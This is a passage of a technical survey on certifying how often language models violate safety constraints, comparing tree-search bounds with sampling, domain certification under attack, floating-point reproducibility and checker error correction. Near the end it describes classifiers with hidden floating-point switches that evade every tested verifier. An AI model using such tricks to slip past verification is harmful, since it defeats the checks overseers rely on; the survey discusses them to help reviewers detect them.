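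Tree search does much better than sampling on a small budget, and the two are about equal after 4,000 to 6,000 passes. Beyond that, sampling should do better, because quadrupling the number of draws halves the width of its interval. On toxicity, the search used seven times as many passes at the last tolerance as at the one before, and its gap narrowed by only a fifth.

Some of the calculation's assumptions favour the search. With 36 draws, the interval is widest, at 0.34, when half the responses pass. If all of them pass, its width is 0.10, well below the search's mean gap. Responses that end before the 32nd token need fewer forward passes, so the same budget allows more draws. The calculation also compares the search's average gap over 300 inputs with a single interval, and the gap on a given input may be far above or below that average.

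Counting only forward passes leaves out the time spent on the checker. On toxicity, BEAVER's tree grew by an average of 6.4 nodes per pass, and the classifier had to check each one, which took 73% of the running time. A sampler that applies the same rule classifies only one new prefix per pass.

Requiring higher confidence favours the search, because its bounds are certain at any budget. If the trend between the last two tolerances continues, sampling's 95% interval on insecure code would become narrower than the gap between the search's bounds at about 5,000 passes, and its 99% interval at about 17,000. On toxicity, the corresponding figures are about 4,000 and 8,000 passes. For a one-in-a-billion chance of error on insecure code, sampling would need around 900,000 passes, although this estimate extends the trend to about 150 times the largest budget in the data.

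An evaluator can also combine the two methods. After a search, P equals the lower bound plus the share of the unresolved probability that passes. The evaluator can estimate that share by picking unresolved prefixes at random in proportion to their probability, letting the model finish each one and checking the results. On insecure code, the search leaves a mean gap of 0.247 after 1,160 passes. Another 36 draws would give an interval for the share that is at most 0.34 wide. Because this uncertainty applies only to the unresolved part, the interval for P would be about 0.1 wide, even if the evaluator counts the 2% or so that the program pruned as entirely unknown. Under the same conditions, spending all 2,320 passes on either method alone would give a width of 0.2 or more. The combined interval has a 95% confidence level and always lies within the deterministic bounds.

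### How the spread of the output changes the comparison

The crossing point depends heavily on the decoding settings. When Suresh and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B as it would run at temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8 and top-k 20, the mean gap on insecure code fell from 0.248 to 0.011, the number of passes the search used fell from 1,134 to 305, and the number of open inputs fell from 144 to 9. Nine draws would use about as many passes as this search and could give an interval 0.65 wide. Matching the gap of 0.011 by sampling could take 32,000 draws, or a million passes. If operators will run a model only with such settings, the search is clearly better on this task, although its bounds then cover only those settings.

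Short answers with few alternatives have the same effect. In the December 2025 version of the paper, the models answered 100 mathematics problems with short formulas, and a solver checked whether each formula was correct. For Qwen3-4B, the search reached a mean gap of 0.013 in 25 passes, while the sampling baseline had a gap of 0.092 after 49 passes.

An evaluator can estimate the spread before choosing a method. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is 1 if the next token is always certain and 2 if the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. A 32-token response with a probability of 0.003 has a branching factor of 0.003^(−1/32), or about 1.2. The geometric mean of these values over a few sampled responses gives a rough estimate of the model's branching factor for a given input.

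If the branching factor is B, a typical response of L tokens has a probability of about 1/Bᴸ. The search can classify the response only if this probability is above the tolerance.

| Branching factor | Typical probability of a 32-token response | Can a search with a tolerance of 0.001 classify it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.047 | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.003 | yes |
| 1.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | no |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | no |

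A search with this tolerance works up to a factor of about 1.24 for 32 tokens and 1.07 for 100. These figures are only a guide, because a few probable responses can coexist with many improbable ones.

The training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant helps the search. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that it sharply concentrates the probability of the early tokens. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that the branching factor of Llama models falls as a response grows longer. But the factor stays above 1, so each extra token still makes a typical response less probable.

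### Choosing a method

An evaluator without access to token probabilities has to sample, and many commercial services do not provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and found that 164 (23%) returned token probabilities. Most of those returned probabilities for only the top 5 to 20 tokens. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini models stopped returning token probabilities with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them.

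A search can work with the top 20 tokens if it counts the rest as pruned, but the service must let the evaluator continue from any chosen prefix. Suresh and colleagues recommend their method for open-weight models and for developers who test their own models.

With full access, the choice depends on the claim and on how the probability is distributed.

| Claim | A few responses have most of the probability | Many responses share the probability |
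|---|---|---|
| The input is risky | search | sampling, or a search if violations start in the first few tokens |
| The input is safe | search | sampling, with at least 29 draws for a threshold of 0.9 |
| A violation is possible | search | sampling first, then a search for violations only |

The tolerance tests show that a search needs more computation to call an input safe than to call it risky. When Suresh and colleagues lowered the tolerance on insecure code from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of risky inputs rose only from 100 to 108, but the number of safe inputs rose from 24 to 93. Most of the risky verdicts had taken about 200 passes, so an evaluator who only wants to find risky inputs can stop early, but one who wants to approve inputs has to use more computation to reach a lower tolerance or switch to sampling.

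One example is enough to show that a violation is possible, however the evaluator found it. A short sample is the first step that takes the least computing, since it reveals common violations and gives a much better lower limit on their rate than a search does. If the sample contains no violations, the evaluator can search for rarer ones and calculate their exact probability. Every unmodified model at temperature 1 gives some probability to every response, so the claim that a violation is possible is informative only if it includes the violation's probability. A violation with a probability of 10⁻⁶ will probably occur in a product that answers the same input millions of times, but one with a probability of 10⁻³⁴, the smallest positive bound in the experiments on Phi-4, will not.

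## Extending a guarantee from one input to many

Whichever method is used, the bounds for one input do not carry over to a reworded input, because every probability behind them comes from a forward pass over the whole input. If a user asks the toy model to "list" the files instead of "show" them, the first forward pass might give `rm` a probability of 0.01 or 0.5, and the bounds of 0.66 and 0.83 for the original request would not rule out either value.

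*Compared to What?* (2026), a paper on testing models with pairs of similar prompts, cites a large body of work showing that models react to changes that preserve a prompt's meaning. In an extreme case, Angell and colleagues' estimates for Phi-4 differed by a factor of 300 million between a request and its paraphrase. A developer whose users will phrase requests in millions of ways therefore needs a claim about all those inputs, or about a stated share of them.

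### Sampling the inputs and bounding each one

Suresh and colleagues treat the input as a random draw from a distribution they construct. For the code task, they start with 32 unfinished programs and a set of personas, short paragraphs that make the request look legitimate. One persona describes a tool that writes vulnerable code for security research. A generator copies the persona's sentences in order and, after each sentence, inserts each of 32 extra instructions with 5% probability. It produces 128 different contexts for each program, or 4,096 inputs in total. The same procedure gives 10,000 inputs for privacy and 5,000 for toxicity.

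They then drew 300 inputs at random for each task, ran BEAVER on each one and counted the risky verdicts. BEAVER always gives the same verdict for the same input, so only the choice of inputs is random, and a Clopper–Pearson interval applies to the count. On the code task, 155 of the 300 inputs were risky for Llama-3.3-70B, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 45.9% to 57.4% for the share of risky inputs.

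This interval is for the share of inputs that BEAVER would certify as risky, which can be smaller than the share that are risky. For Llama, 25 of the other inputs were safe and 120 were open, meaning that the threshold of 0.9 lay between their bounds. The lower end of the interval, 45.9%, is still a valid lower limit on the true share, because every input that BEAVER certifies as risky is risky. The upper end is not a valid upper limit, because any of the open inputs may be risky too. If all of them were, the share in the sample would be 275 out of 300, or 92%.

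A valid upper limit on the true risky share has to come from the safe verdicts. With 25 safe inputs in 300, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the share that BEAVER would certify as safe is about 5%, so the true risky share is at most about 95%. The last column of the table shows this calculation for four of the published results.

| Model and task | Risky / safe / open | Share certified as risky (95% interval) | Limits on the true risky share |
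|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 / 25 / 120 | 45.9% to 57.4% | 46% to 95% |
| Qwen3-30B, insecure code | 97 / 57 / 146 | 27.1% to 37.9% | 27% to 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B, toxicity | 281 / 1 / 18 | 90.3% to 96.1% | 90% to nearly 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, toxicity | 54 / 142 / 104 | 13.8% to 22.8% | 14% to 58% |

Open inputs also affect comparisons between models. On insecure code, Llama's whole interval lies above Qwen3-30B's, but the limits on the true shares overlap, so the data do not show which model is risky on more inputs. On toxicity, the data show that Gemma-3-12B is worse than Qwen3-4B, since 90% is well above 58%.

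On privacy, the lower limit for every model was above 42%. The lowest limits were 27% on insecure code and 14% on toxicity. The paper's introduction applies the 42% figure to all three tasks, but the results support it only for privacy.

Because these distributions are finite, an evaluator could check every input instead of sampling. At the reported speed of 300 inputs in under 25 minutes, BEAVER would check all 4,096 code inputs in less than six hours. The share certified as risky would then be exact, although the open inputs would still be undecided.

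### Sampling both the inputs and the outputs

An evaluator can also sample both inputs and responses, by drawing a random input, having the model respond once and running the checker on the response. Suresh and colleagues classify the bias and knowledge comprehension certificates of Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) as statistical guarantees that rely on sampling. Others have extended the approach to multi-turn conversations and to tool selection by AI agents.

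If each observation is one response to one freshly drawn input, a Clopper–Pearson interval bounds the average violation rate over the distribution:

q = Σ Pr(input) × p(input), over all inputs.

The overall violation rate q is the chance that a random user gets a violating response, and it can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose one model violates the constraint 1% of the time on every input, while another always violates it on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. Both have q = 1%. At a threshold of 0.9, none of the first model's inputs are risky, but 1% of the second model's are.

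The average does limit the share of risky inputs. Every risky input has a violation rate above 10%, so if a share r of inputs are risky, q is at least 0.1 × r. An evaluator who sees no violations in 299 draws can state with 95% confidence that q is below 1%, and so that fewer than 10% of inputs are risky. Applying BEAVER to each input gives a stronger result. If it certified all of 299 random inputs as safe, the evaluator could state with the same confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs are risky, but the search would take far more forward passes than sampling.

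The calculation requires a new input for every response. Suppose an evaluator draws 30 inputs, samples ten responses to each and finds no violations. Treating the 300 responses as independent gives an upper limit of 0.99% on q. But if each input either always or never leads to a violation, the repeats add no information, and the correct limit is 9.5%, based on 30 draws.

*Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language designed to keep the draws independent. The user describes the possible prompts as a graph, and the program samples random parts of the graph and turns each into a prompt. The paper's examples include specifications for privacy and for models that interpret images in self-driving cars.

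### Sampling the reasoning and bounding the answer

Sampling and verification can be combined similarly for long outputs. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long text before writing a short answer. The reasoning is usually too long and varied for a tree search, but the answer may not be. Suresh and colleagues therefore sample the reasoning, add it to the input and run BEAVER only on the answer. The bounds hold with certainty for that reasoning text, but they depend on which text was sampled.

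They used this method to test whether reading the reasoning is enough to judge the answer. They took ten inputs from each of two tasks, toxicity and insecure code, and sampled 50 reasoning texts per input from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They labelled a reasoning text as safe if its last three paragraphs stated a refusal, for toxicity, or if its last block of code passed the checker, for insecure code.

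| Model | Task | Safe reasoning texts, out of 500 | Of these, texts with a risky answer | Inputs with both risky and safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) | 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | insecure code | 49 | 11 (22%) | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | insecure code | 164 | 80 (49%) | 5 of 10 |

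On toxicity, a decision to refuse in the reasoning suggested a safer answer. When the reasoning did not end in a refusal, the answer was risky 58% of the time for the DeepSeek model and 51% for the Qwen model.

Suresh and colleagues attribute the 49% on insecure code to incomplete drafts in the model's reasoning. In the cases they inspected, the draft passed only because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then included that line. The result therefore shows that reading the reasoning can miss the risk, but it does not show that the model departed from a safe plan.

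The last column shows why one reasoning text is not enough. For the DeepSeek model, most inputs led to a risky answer after some reasoning texts and a safe answer after others. The percentages come from only ten inputs per task, so they are weak evidence of how often this would happen on other inputs.

The satisfaction probability P for the whole input is the average over all possible reasoning texts, and an evaluator can estimate bounds on it from a sample of them. Suppose the lower bounds for 50 texts average 0.75 and the upper bounds average 0.85. The formula behind the Okamoto bound, which also applies to averages of values between 0 and 1, gives a margin of 0.19 at 95% confidence, so P lies between 0.56 and 1. With 1,000 texts and the same averages, the margin falls to 0.04, and P lies between 0.71 and 0.89.

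### Bounding every input by construction

A guarantee over a sampled distribution does not extend to inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose BEAVER certifies 300 random inputs from the toxicity distribution as safe. The evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 5,000 inputs are risky, but up to 49 could still be risky, and an attacker needs only one. The attacker can also write an input outside the 5,000. A certificate that many inputs are risky is more informative about attacks, because if at least 46% of the contexts work, an attacker who tries a few will probably succeed.

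Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, change the system so that a bound holds for every possible input. They want to keep a specialised product, such as a medical chatbot, on its subject even under attack. Their method, VALID, combines a capable language model with a small guide model trained on text from the permitted subject. The guide model assigns a probability to each response but is not given the user's input, so no input can directly influence that probability.

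VALID works as follows:

1. The language model writes a response y, which has N tokens, to the input x.
2. The program divides the probability of y under the language model by its probability under the guide. It returns y if the ratio is at most 2ᵏᴺ, where k is a setting.
3. If the ratio is higher, the program tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee is that, for every input x,

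Pr(VALID returns y | x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y),

where G(y) is the guide's probability for the response. The proof is short. VALID can return y only if the language model's probability for it is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Each attempt therefore produces and accepts y with at most that probability, and there are at most T attempts.

Suppose k = 2 and T = 1, and a forbidden response has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the guide. The limit on the probability of producing this response is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker may find an input that makes the language model almost certain to write it, but the ratio is then far above 4¹⁰ and the program rejects the response. If the attacker keeps the ratio low enough to pass, the language model will almost never write the response. A permitted response of the same length, with a probability of 0.05 per token under the guide, has a much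 higher limit of about 10⁻⁷.

The inequality limits the probability of each forbidden response separately, not their total probability. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. That limit works for a single response, but if a million different forbidden responses each had a probability of 10⁻⁹, one of them would appear about every 100 seconds.

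Adding up the limits does not help much. For responses of N tokens, the total is at most 2ᵏᴺ × T times the guide's total probability for all forbidden responses of that length. With k = 2, T = 1 and 32 tokens, the multiplier is about 2 × 10¹⁹, so the total is useful only if the guide gives forbidden responses almost no probability. Emde and colleagues call the total intractable and instead report the highest limit for any response in a finite set of off-topic examples. They call this a domain certificate, and it holds for every input but only for the responses in the set.

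The method also rejects good answers. The medical test used Llama-3-8B as the language model and a guide with 184 million parameters. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ on every off-topic example, the program rejected 15% of the permitted responses. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, a smaller share of questions got a correct, unrejected answer as the limit became stricter.

| Limit on each off-topic example | Score on PubMedQA |
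|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

More attempts reduce these rejections, but the limit grows in proportion to T.

The guide does not receive the input, so it cannot check whether a response fits the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year." This is a reasonable answer when a user asks how often to file a tax report but not how often to shower, and VALID may accept it in both cases. The guide is also too weak to distinguish some similar sentences with opposite meanings, so VALID can keep a model on its subject but cannot ensure that its advice is correct. The guarantee holds only when the language model runs with the guide, and anyone who has the model's weights can run it without the guide.

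### Splitting the input space of a small network

For a small network with numerical inputs, an evaluator can bound the violation rate over a whole distribution of inputs without sampling. The network is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the input, as when a controller reads noisy sensors. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) compute such bounds in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their search is much like BEAVER's, but it divides the space of inputs instead of the tree of outputs.

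The search starts with one box that contains every possible input. For each box, the program calculates a range that contains every output the network can give for inputs in that box. If the whole range satisfies the constraint, the box passes, and if the whole range violates it, the box fails. Otherwise the program splits the box in two and repeats the check on each half. It calculates the bounds from the passed and failed boxes in the same way that BEAVER calculates them from the leaves of its tree.

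Suppose a network simply adds two inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 1.4. The true satisfaction probability is 0.82. A box in which both inputs are between 0 and 0.5 has outputs from 0 to 1, so it passes. If both are between 0.5 and 1, the outputs run from 1 to 2, and the program has to split the box. Dividing the whole square evenly gives these bounds:

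| Boxes | Pass | Fail | Undecided | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 16 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| 64 | 49 | 6 | 9 | 0.77 to 0.91 |

The undecided boxes are the ones near the boundary between passing and failing inputs, and a good search splits only those.

In a real network the ranges are harder to calculate. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, passes a lower and an upper limit through each layer, but it ignores how values depend on each other. If one neuron computes x, another computes −x and a third adds them, the sum is always 0, yet for x between 0 and 1 interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Boetius and colleagues use a tighter method called CROWN, which bounds the outputs by linear functions of the inputs. A range that is too wide leaves more boxes to split, but the bounds on P are still correct.

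The method is provably sound if the ranges are valid, and with suitable splitting rules it provably settles, eventually, any question whose answer is not exactly on the threshold. The proof does not account for rounding errors. The method also requires a distribution for which the probability of a box has an exact formula, such as independent variables or a Bayesian network.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks with five input variables that help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. For three of the networks, the table gives bounds on the share of inputs for which the network breaks a safety rule. The exact rates come from another program, which took 4.5 to 12.5 hours on more powerful hardware.

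| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% |
| 4,9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% |
| 5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% |

Bounds that hold with certainty take much more computation here than a sampling estimate. About 6,000 random inputs would give a 95% confidence interval as narrow as the one-hour bounds for the first network, and a computer can run such a small network 6,000 times in well under a second.

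The same bounds can show whether a network meets a fairness standard. Suppose a network approves between 42% and 45% of disadvantaged applicants and between 48% and 50% of the others. The ratio of the two rates is then at least 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, which meets a common standard of 0.8. In a test of this kind based on US census data, the program finished within 30 minutes for up to seven input variables but reached the one-hour time limit with eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values.

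The number of boxes is the main obstacle. Halving every side of every box multiplies their number by 4 with two inputs, by 32 with five and by 512 with nine. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use fewer boxes by cutting along the boundary. Their program runs the network on random points in the most probable undecided box and favours points whose outputs are close to the limit. It then fits a regression tree, a series of yes-or-no cuts that separates points with different outputs, and uses the resulting regions as new boxes. The random points only guide the cuts, and CROWN still has to verify each box, so the bounds hold with certainty.

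On nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, the gaps were between 0.015 and 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for an earlier tool, ProbStar, and the program was faster on every network. A branch-and-bound baseline did not finish within two hours on any of them. But that baseline always cut the longest side of a box, whereas Boetius and colleagues got their best results with a rule that estimates which cut will tighten the range most, so the comparison does not show that the new method beats the best version of theirs. On a network with nine inputs that controls a rocket landing, the gaps ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, and a gap of 0.65 leaves the answer largely undetermined.

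No rule for cutting can be efficient on every network unless #P-hard problems can be solved efficiently. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that counting the inputs with a given property is #P-hard even for binarized networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1. Dividing that count by the number of possible inputs gives the probability that a uniformly random input has the property. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, much like the proofs about language models.

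Their program, NPAQ, approximates the count. The user chooses an error ε and an error probability δ, and the program returns a number r such that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

count / (1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ count × (1 + ε).

With ε = 0.5 and a true count of 3,000, r is between 2,000 and 4,500. This is a statistical guarantee, like a confidence interval, but its error is relative to the true count, so it remains useful when violations are extremely rare.

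NPAQ translates the network and the property into a logical formula. It then divides the solutions at random into many groups of roughly equal size, counts one group with a program that finds solutions to formulas, and multiplies by the number of groups. If there are 1,024 groups and the one it counts has 40 solutions, the estimate is 40,960. Finding the solutions can take exponential time in the worst case, so the method does not contradict the hardness results for relative error. Baluta and colleagues report that its running time, unlike that of ordinary sampling, did not depend on the true count.

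NPAQ solved 97% of 1,056 test formulas within 24 hours each, for networks with up to about 51,000 parameters. Language models have billions of parameters, and their inputs are much harder to divide. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰ possible 100-token prompts, and nobody has an exact formula for how often users will send each one.

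## Checking a finished guarantee

A reviewer usually receives a violation rate and a short description of the method, and has to find out whether the rate applies to the product people will use. The verified model and the served model can differ in four ways even if they have the same name.

| What may differ | Sign of a fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The certificate names a model but gives no checksum, a short fingerprint computed from the weight files | Compare checksums, and repeat the calculation if they differ |
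| Numerical precision | The evaluator used 16-bit weights and the product runs a version compressed to 8 or 4 bits | Verify the compressed version |
| Decoding settings | The certificate does not mention temperature, top-k or top-p | Verify with the product's settings |
| Length limit | The product allows longer responses than the evaluator examined | Repeat the calculation with the product's limit |

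A lower temperature usually makes violations rarer, but it can make them more common. Suppose a model answers with a single token. One violating answer has a probability of 0.09, and 91 harmless answers have a probability of 0.01 each. At temperature 1, the probability P of a harmless answer is 0.91, so the input is safe at a threshold of 0.9. At temperature 0.5, P falls to 0.53, and under greedy decoding the model always gives the violating answer.

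When Suresh and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7 with top-p and top-k cut-offs, 142 of the 300 verdicts on insecure code changed. The number of risky inputs fell from 103 to 102, so a reviewer who compared only the totals would have missed the changed verdicts.

If the constraint is prefix-closed, a risky verdict still holds when the length limit is raised, but a safe verdict may not, because the extra tokens may contain a violation.

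A reviewer who has access only to the finished service can still test whether it matches the evaluator's records. Suppose the records give `ls` a 60% probability of being the first token, but 700 of 1,000 responses from the service begin with it. The 95% confidence interval for the service's rate is 67% to 73%, so the service is probably running a different model or different settings.

### Why the same model gives different probabilities

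Two runs with identical weights and settings can produce different probabilities. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which a program adds them can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if the program adds from left to right, because each 1,004 rounds back to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

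A forward pass contains a vast number of such sums. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch's size. One user's probabilities therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that services give varying results. The lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

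In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by running four models 50 times on the same questions alongside other requests. They recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, but about 1% varied by 5 points. Larger batches caused more variation, and probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 were the least stable.

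This pattern follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. If a token's score shifts by a small amount s, its probability q changes by about q(1 − q)s. With s = 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 0.025, or 5%, while a probability of 0.001 changes by 0.0001, or 10%. Bounds on rare violations can therefore change a lot in relative terms even when the absolute change is small. Relative changes also multiply across tokens, so if each of ten tokens becomes 10% more probable, the response as a whole becomes about 2.6 times as probable.

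Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, compared model outputs across twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In one example, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, where "have" was slightly more likely, so even greedy decoding gave a different response. Both runs used BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Doing the calculations in 32 bits removed most of the variation.

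BEAVER's verdicts are also repeatable only if the token probabilities are. Suresh and colleagues report that two runs with the same settings gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 inputs because the server returned slightly different probabilities. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking for the same search at several batch sizes and seeing how many digits of the bounds agree.

One repair is to use batch-invariant routines, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, adopted them. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the resulting loss of throughput at about 61.5% for the first version of these routines and 34% for SGLang's. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism could cut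 its whole batch's throughput by 56%.

The time overhead has since fallen. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports batch-invariant serving that takes 4% to 17% longer per token than standard settings. Existing deterministic modes take 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard settings.

A reviewer should still test any mode that a vendor describes as deterministic. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched scores in the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. The tests varied the batch size, whether the server read a text all at once or generated it token by token, and whether it reused earlier calculations. An evaluator's search and a user's conversation can differ in all of these ways.

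### Rounding a bound outward

Rounding can also make the final sum wrong. Suppose the upper bound on P is 0.88 and the program has yet to add a million discarded tokens, each with a probability of 0.000000025. Their total is 0.025, so the correct bound is 0.905. But in 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so each addition rounds back to 0.88. The program then wrongly classifies the input as risky at a threshold of 0.9.

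Outward rounding prevents this by rounding the upper bound up and the lower bound down after every addition. The program by Kohlen and colleagues uses it. In the example, it gives a correct but loose bound of about 0.94, and with 64-bit numbers it gives 0.905 to nine decimal places. Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built outward rounding into a model checker using controls that ordinary processors provide. A reviewer should be suspicious of a certificate that gives many decimal places but no information about precision or rounding.

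Outward rounding produces limits that contain the result of exact arithmetic, but the served model rounds its results, so its output can fall outside those limits. Suppose a network adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is 512, and a verifier that follows this order computes 512 as both the lower and upper limit. If the served network instead starts with 16,777,216 and adds the ones to it, each added 1 is lost to rounding, and the result after the subtraction is 0.

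*No Soundness in the Real World* describes image classifiers with hidden switches built from such sums. On one graphics processor, the same classifier recognised 0.11% of handwritten digits when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten. All ten verifier configurations tested missed a switch triggered by a change of precision. Such a switch requires a malicious designer, so the risk is greatest when the reviewer does not trust the supplier of the weights.

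The verifier's bounds hold for the served network if the network always performs its operations in the same order and the verifier matches that order, as well as the network's precision and rounding. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) also suggests using networks that run on integer arithmetic, which avoids floating-point error.

If the order is unknown, the evaluator can add an error margin of nδ for n tokens, as with an imitation model. Here δ is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the verified and served models give to any set of next tokens. With δ = 0.001 and 32 tokens, an upper bound of 0.88 becomes 0.912, which is no longer low enough to show that the input is risky. Measuring δ over a few runs doesn't prove that later runs will stay within it, so the certificate should state that the margin is empirical.

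### When the checker is wrong

Suppose 1% of a model's responses truly violate the constraint. The checker misses 20% of the violations and wrongly fails 2% of the clean responses. For every 100,000 responses, it gives these results:

| | Checker fails it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,780 | 97,220 | 100,000 |

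The measured rate is about 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate. A tree search that resolved every response would bound the measured quantity exactly, at 2.78%, but that quantity is not the true rate.

A reviewer cannot detect the checker's errors from a certificate that does not compare the checker with human judgement. Another warning sign is a result that depends on an arbitrary cutoff. When Suresh and colleagues raised their toxicity classifier's cutoff for failing a response from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of risky inputs for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201 out of 318.

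If the checker's error rates are known, a formula long used for medical screening tests recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

The detection rate is the share of violations that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean responses that it flags. In the example, the checker flags 2.78% of all responses, its detection rate is 80%, and its false-alarm rate is 2%, so the violation rate is (0.0278 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.01, or 1%.

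In practice, the checker's error rates are estimated from a sample of responses labelled by people, which reintroduces statistical error. Suppose the checker fails 20 of 1,000 responses that people labelled clean. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is then 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if the detection rate is exactly 80%, the true violation rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2.0%. The certain bound on the checker's verdicts therefore gives only a confidence interval for the true rate.

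Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test answers and the human labels. They simulated a judge that passes 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test answers and 200 human labels. For all but a few values of the true accuracy, intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

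Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the same correction in a pass-or-fail test in *Noisy but Valid*. If the permitted rate is 2%, the checker in the example would flag 0.02 + 0.78 × 0.02 = 3.56% of outputs from a model exactly at that rate. The test subtracts a margin for sampling error from this figure to set the pass threshold. With 100,000 checker verdicts and human labels for 100 violations and 1,000 clean responses, the threshold is 2.83%, so the model just passes with its measured rate of 2.78%. With only 500 clean responses, the threshold falls to 2.54% and the same model fails. The margin uses a bell-curve approximation, so it is less reliable when the labelled sample contains few checker errors.

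### How to spend the human labels

When violations are rare, the correction can take more human labels than labelling responses directly. According to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, measuring the 1% rate in the example to within 10% of its value would take about 130,000 human labels with the correction. Labelling random responses directly would take about 38,000. In tests on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judge models improved on human labels alone, although a judge did on another benchmark.

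A better plan for the example is to label separate samples of the failed and passed responses. About 29% of the failed responses and 0.2% of the passed ones are true violations. If the evaluator already knows precisely what share of responses the checker fails, labelling about 2,700 failed and 9,600 passed responses gives the same precision as labelling 38,000 randomly chosen responses.

The labelled responses have to come from the same model and input. Suppose the evaluator reuses a labelled set in which half the responses are violations. The checker fails 41% of that set, 9 percentage points below the true rate. Prediction-powered inference would add those 9 points to the measured 2.8% and give 11.8%. Labelling failed and passed responses separately has the same problem. The screening formula still gives 1% because it uses separate error rates for violations and clean responses, but it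 assumes those rates are the same in the labelled set and the measured responses.

If a few responses have most of the probability, people can read every response that the search found and replace the checker's verdicts with their own. This gives deterministic lower and upper bounds, without statistical error, on how often the model violates the constraint as those people interpret it.

### Missing probability, stopping rules and recomputation

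For a tree search, the probabilities of the passed, failed, unresolved and pruned responses must add up to 1, apart from rounding. If the total is less than 1, the reviewer should add the missing amount to the upper bound on violations.

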